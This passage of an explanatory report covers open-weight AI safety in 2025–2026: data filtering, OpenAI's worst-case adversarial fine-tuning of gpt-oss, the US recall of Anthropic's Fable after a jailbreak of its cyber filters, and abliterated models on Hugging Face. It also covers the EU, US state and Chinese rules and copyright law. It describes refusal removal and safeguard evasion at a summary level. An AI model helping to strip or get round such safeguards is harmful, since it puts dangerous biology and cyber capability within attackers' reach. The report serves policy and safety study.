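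Earlier versions of the technique also wasted a lot of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With the original form of the method, the fully trained model performed about as well as a lightly filtered model did after 20% of its training. GRAM came much closer to normal performance. The largest experiments with this family of methods, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used models of up to 32 billion weights, less than a twentieth the size of GLM-5.3, but they aimed to remove unwanted behaviour that models pick up in later training.

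### Which dangers can be left out

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It seems to do little about general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into producing it, possibly because their training included fewer examples of what to avoid. Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medicine, where their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

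Specialised biology is the most promising candidate for this approach, but even there the boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge can be blurred. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, predictions worsened mainly for one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. The filtered model may have learned what it needed from non-viral proteins, or the unfiltered model may have predicted this family poorly to begin with.

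Cybersecurity is harder to separate. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack, and both depend on being good at programming, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers and tested how well the model predicted more of them. A model could do badly on that test and still be able to break into a server, so the result isn't strong evidence that cybersecurity skill can be separated. Removing the skill itself would probably mean removing much of what customers pay for.

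### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

A developer can test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests, which gives little evidence of what it can do after someone alters it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that a capable attacker could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

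OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

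For biology, they taught the model to search the web while answering, and gave it expert datasets and laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. The biggest gains came on questions the released model had refused to answer. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero, while the altered model did better than human experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

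OpenAI compared this altered version of gpt-oss with a version of o3, one of its closed models, that had its refusals removed. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model from China, with web browsing.

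Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures had little to do with security and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned good ideas too early.

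That result supports the view that cyber skill depends on general ability, but it also limits how long the test stays valid. Better software around the model could help it manage its time and divide up the work, and the model's owner can add this software years later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate software might have raised the scores.

They also did not try the attack of training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed from its training data, though they note that this might have made the model more capable. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. The halving seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, did no better on biology than gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* removed suspect documents much more thoroughly,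 which may be why its filter had a clear effect.

### Why OpenAI released it, and the objections

OpenAI had two main reasons to think the release was acceptable. First, the altered model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Second, comparable open models already existed. On most biology tests, at least one scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss without web browsing. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025, confirms that these results contributed to the decision.

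The researchers gave the hostile training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models they compared it with. Those models might also have done better with that training, which would have made gpt-oss's contribution look even smaller.

Judging each release by what is already available lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some scale and the best open model has 40. If each release is only 3 points better than the last, the seventh passes 60, though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also looking at absolute risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly did this, because the "High" level does not change when a competitor publishes a model.

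Availability is also a matter of degree. A model that only a few experts can run is less available than one that works on an office computer, even if both get the same score. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the things their comparison left out. Existing models still matter, because if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one mostly inconveniences honest users.

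### Whether later releases had the same test

OpenAI has applied the gpt-oss results to at least one later open release. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that these models, which classify content according to a customer's rules, are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so it concluded that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. That is reasonable for a model with the same underlying abilities, and it takes much less work than repeating the estimate.

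It is unclear whether Amazon did anything similar for Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. The download page lists 598 billion weights. Amazon (2026) focused its launch post on coding, office work, speed and price. In its safety framework, Amazon promises safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, for example in helping someone to build a chemical or biological weapon. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published an evaluation of an earlier hosted model, Nova 2.0 Lite, covering such weapons and cyberattacks. Similar tests would be a sensible start for Ergo, but an open model also needs testing after hostile fine-tuning.

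It is also unclear whether Mistral, a French company, published a worst-case test for its open model Large 4. In Amazon's comparison, Large 4 scores well below Ergo on most coding tests, and Ergo scores below the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro on several. Amazon and Mistral could therefore argue that their models add little to what attackers can already download. Coding scores alone can't show that, because hostile training changed gpt-oss's biology results far more than its cyber results. Outsiders can now run worst-case tests on both models, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but too late to affect the decision to publish them.

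## Law and enforcement when an AI safeguard fails or is removed, in 2026

A government can still act after a model's release if the seller runs the model on its own servers. The United States first did this in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its earlier AI controls had covered chips rather than models, according to Lawfare.

### From release to recall and back

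Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable's cybersecurity filters. At least five other companies also called.

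Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and also worked on other models. Officials replied that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reports.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived soon after 5 p.m. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

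Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would in effect force the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order was formally a licence requirement for foreigners, but the government meant it as a recall.

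Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when a second letter dropped the requirement on Mythos for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable stayed restricted (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

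In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Detailing its commitments, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and notify officials when it finds a significant jailbreak. It did not promise a safeguard that nobody can evade.

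Accounts differ on how much the safeguards had to improve. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a tester can consider a safeguard strong and still want a known weakness fixed. But officials never announced a passing standard that other developers could aim for.

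### A narrow flaw in a powerful model

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials talking to journalists. One official said Anthropic had released the models knowing they could be jailbroken, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

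Officials also addressed the objection that other models could do the same things, saying they did not regard those models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in Fable's filters matters more than a large one in a weaker model's, because getting past Fable's filters gives access to greater capabilities.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw this narrow, it would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer, since none can prevent all jailbreaks.

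Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the flaw itself, since much weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable. The government's stronger argument is that the next jailbreak might release more of Mythos's capabilities. That worry is reasonable, but one minor jailbreak is weak evidence for it. Every other hosted model on sale would also have failed a rule that allowed no jailbreaks. A useful standard would have to measure how much capability a jailbreak releases.

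### The is-informed letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

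The procedure is fast because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but don't have to approve a letter (S&P Global (2026)). He also said the June order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

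Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners worldwide.

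It is also doubtful that a person who queries Fable receives an export, because the weights never leave the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review considers an argument the department could make, that giving customers access might count as releasing the technology because they can use that access for distillation.

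The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the suit. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours, so nobody paid a penalty.

This was about as easy a test of enforcement as there could be, because the government knew who ran the model, could call its chief executive, and needed only one company to switch it off. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June order on AI.

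A bill introduced in July would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

### Why there is no recall for downloaded weights

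Within days of the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Lawfare called this the market's reply, since Z.ai advertised the model's borderless access. If the American government had then decided that GLM-5.2 was too dangerous, it could have asked Z.ai to delete the file and Hugging Face to stop distributing it. But anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it, and no list of those people exists.

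American export law also does not restrict published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration put controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Requiring a licence to send a file to China would make little sense when anyone there can already download it, but the exemption also lets a developer avoid the controls by publishing the weights.

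The government's newer arrangements have the same gap. The framework for testing advanced models before release, which officials showed to companies in August, is voluntary and covers only closed models. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials told the industry they were considering extending it to open-weight models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*).

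A foreign developer is harder to reach even before it publishes. In January 2025, the United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to it. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October 2026, Washington had not used the list against Chinese open-weight developers over claims that they had distilled American models.

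Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing. A model as large as GLM-5.3 runs on data-centre chips, and the companies that rent them out have names, addresses and payment records, so they are much easier to find than someone with a copy of the weights. Controls on computing would be less effective for small models, which run on a laptop.

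### Licence terms

A developer can use the licence that comes with a model's weights to forbid removing its safeguards, but many don't. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Someone who removes the model's refusals therefore hasn't broken the licence, and Z.ai has no grounds to sue.

Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, prohibits users from deliberately removing safety measures, but altered copies appeared on Hugging Face. To enforce the policy, Meta would have to find the person behind each account name, sue in the right country and show what the breach had cost it. No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals.

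Some people who remove safeguards advertise it, which makes them easy to find. On 31 August a company called Abliteration launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, aimed at developers who find models such as Fable too cautious. The company kept a few limits of its own, for example on sexual content involving children and on self-harm. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was shocked that American companies could commercialise dangerous capabilities without any regulation. It also reports that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

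Abliteration had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described its service. The company hosts its model, so the government could presumably send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, if access to a hosted model counts as an export. No such letter is public. The authorities could identify and reach the company, but apparently no law forbids what it sells.

### Hugging Face and uneven removals

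Most altered models circulate through Hugging Face. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the model's refusals (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Both counts rely on uploaders' own labels. The July figure is about one in 450 of the site's 2.9 million models.

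Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model altered to answer everything may not have been designed for any of these purposes. The company seems to decide case by case. In early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in November the same uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted certain conditions, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

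Other uploaders were just as open about their models' purpose. The page for one version of GLM-5.3 said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others. If it removed that model because of its name, an uploader can comply by choosing a less explicit name.

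Hugging Face's record with sexual deepfakes suggests that removals have limited effect. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, so the ban mostly changed where the files were hosted. Hugging Face later removed some of the tools that journalists had reported, but most of the uploaders they had identified appeared to keep their accounts (Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*).

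Hugging Face has more control over its "Spaces", which let visitors run a model in the browser without downloading it. AI Forensics (2026), a watchdog group, examined nearly 500 of them in July. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the requests or uploaded images. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain itself by 20 August. She noted the company's reported claim that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the platform.

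That claim is convincing for models people download and run at home, but less so for Spaces, where requests pass through Hugging Face's own site. A senator's letter imposes no penalty, and no public report describes a fine against the company for hosting altered models.

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing altered models on a mass scale. This distinction is the best argument for acting against platforms. In the cost test, taking down an altered model raises *C* for people who don't know how to make one. The effect may not last, because Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the popular removal tool Heretic, is already working to keep the tool available if platforms ban such models. He objects to only the powerful having unrestricted AI.

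### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is normally the developer. Providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 explain when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The indicative test is whether

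computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original.

This threshold is far too high to cover changes like the removal of GLM-5.3's refusals, which took Anthropic about 2,200 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and a third of that is roughly 930,000. Anthropic would have had to use more than 400 times as much computing to count as a provider. Chip-hours are only a rough measure, because some chips are faster than others, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

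The threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare a small company a developer's paperwork when it fine-tunes a model for customer service. But it is based on the size of a change rather than its effect, and removing a safeguard is a small change with a large effect. The smaller the change needed to remove the safeguard, the further the modifier stays below the threshold. Other laws may still apply to what people do with the altered model.

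The original developer remains a provider and is easier to find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has announced no fine for a removed safeguard.

### State laws that regulate the developer

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
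|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. The laws require these developers to describe in a framework how they manage severe risks, and to follow it, but they do not set a minimum strength for safeguards. A company could comply while publishing a model whose refusals can be removed in an afternoon, as long as it described the risk honestly in its framework.

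People who modify models are mostly not covered by these laws because their revenue is too low. California's definition of a critical incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has also authorised people to modify them.

A draft federal bill could remove even these duties. It would bar states from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that opposes the bill.

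### What China's draft exempts

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, saying that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, which is the kind of access that Lutnick's letter stopped.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and every altered copy made from them should be unaffected. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. That could give Beijing a chance to ask about safeguards before a release, when a developer can still change the model, but the proposal is mainly about controlling technology exports.

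Beijing can identify a Chinese developer and enforce its rules against it, so these controls could be much more effective than anything Washington can do about Z.ai, but only if Beijing chose to use them that way. Beijing has also given Chinese companies a reason to publish early, because the exemption protects anything already published.

### Copyright law's ban on breaking locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, is the closest the country has to a general ban on removing built-in limits. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools made for that purpose. A film studio can use it to sue someone who sells a program for decrypting discs.

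Courts have imposed serious penalties under this law. Gary Bowser belonged to a group that sold devices for running pirated games on Nintendo consoles. In 2022 a federal judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, and he agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case. The authorities could identify Bowser because he helped run a business with customers, and they could prosecute him because the Dominican Republic, where he lived, arrested and deported him.

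Anti-circumvention law fits open-weight models badly. Lexmark, a printer maker, used an electronic handshake to block other companies' cartridges. In 2004 a federal appeals court found that the handshake did not control access to the printer's software, because any owner could read the software straight from the printer's memory. The weights of an open model are just as accessible. Refusal training affects what the model answers but does not stop anyone from reading or copying the weights. It is also uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because a training program, not a human author, sets them.

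The law against breaking digital locks would better fit encrypted weights on a customer's own server. If copyright does cover weights, breaking the encryption to read them looks much more like decrypting a film. The developer would also have a contract with a known customer. For such products, the threat of legal action could add some protection to a lock that cheap equipment can defeat.

Congress wrote exceptions into section 1201 for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exceptions, and those from October 2024 include good-faith security research and the repair of cars, tractors and consumer devices. In the same round, the Copyright Office considered a request to protect researchers who probe AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. It recommended against an exemption because the researchers'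 main problem was that companies could close their accounts, which section 1201 does not govern.

These temporary exceptions cover someone who breaks a lock but not someone who distributes a tool for doing it. A farmer may be allowed to bypass the software lock on a tractor even though nobody can legally sell a program that does so. This hampers repair, but the same distinction would make some sense for AI safeguards. A researcher who removes a model's refusals in private adds little danger, whereas a public tool or an altered copy of the model saves thousands of others the work of removing them.

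A law against distributing altered weights would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any system for licensing them include speech protections either way.
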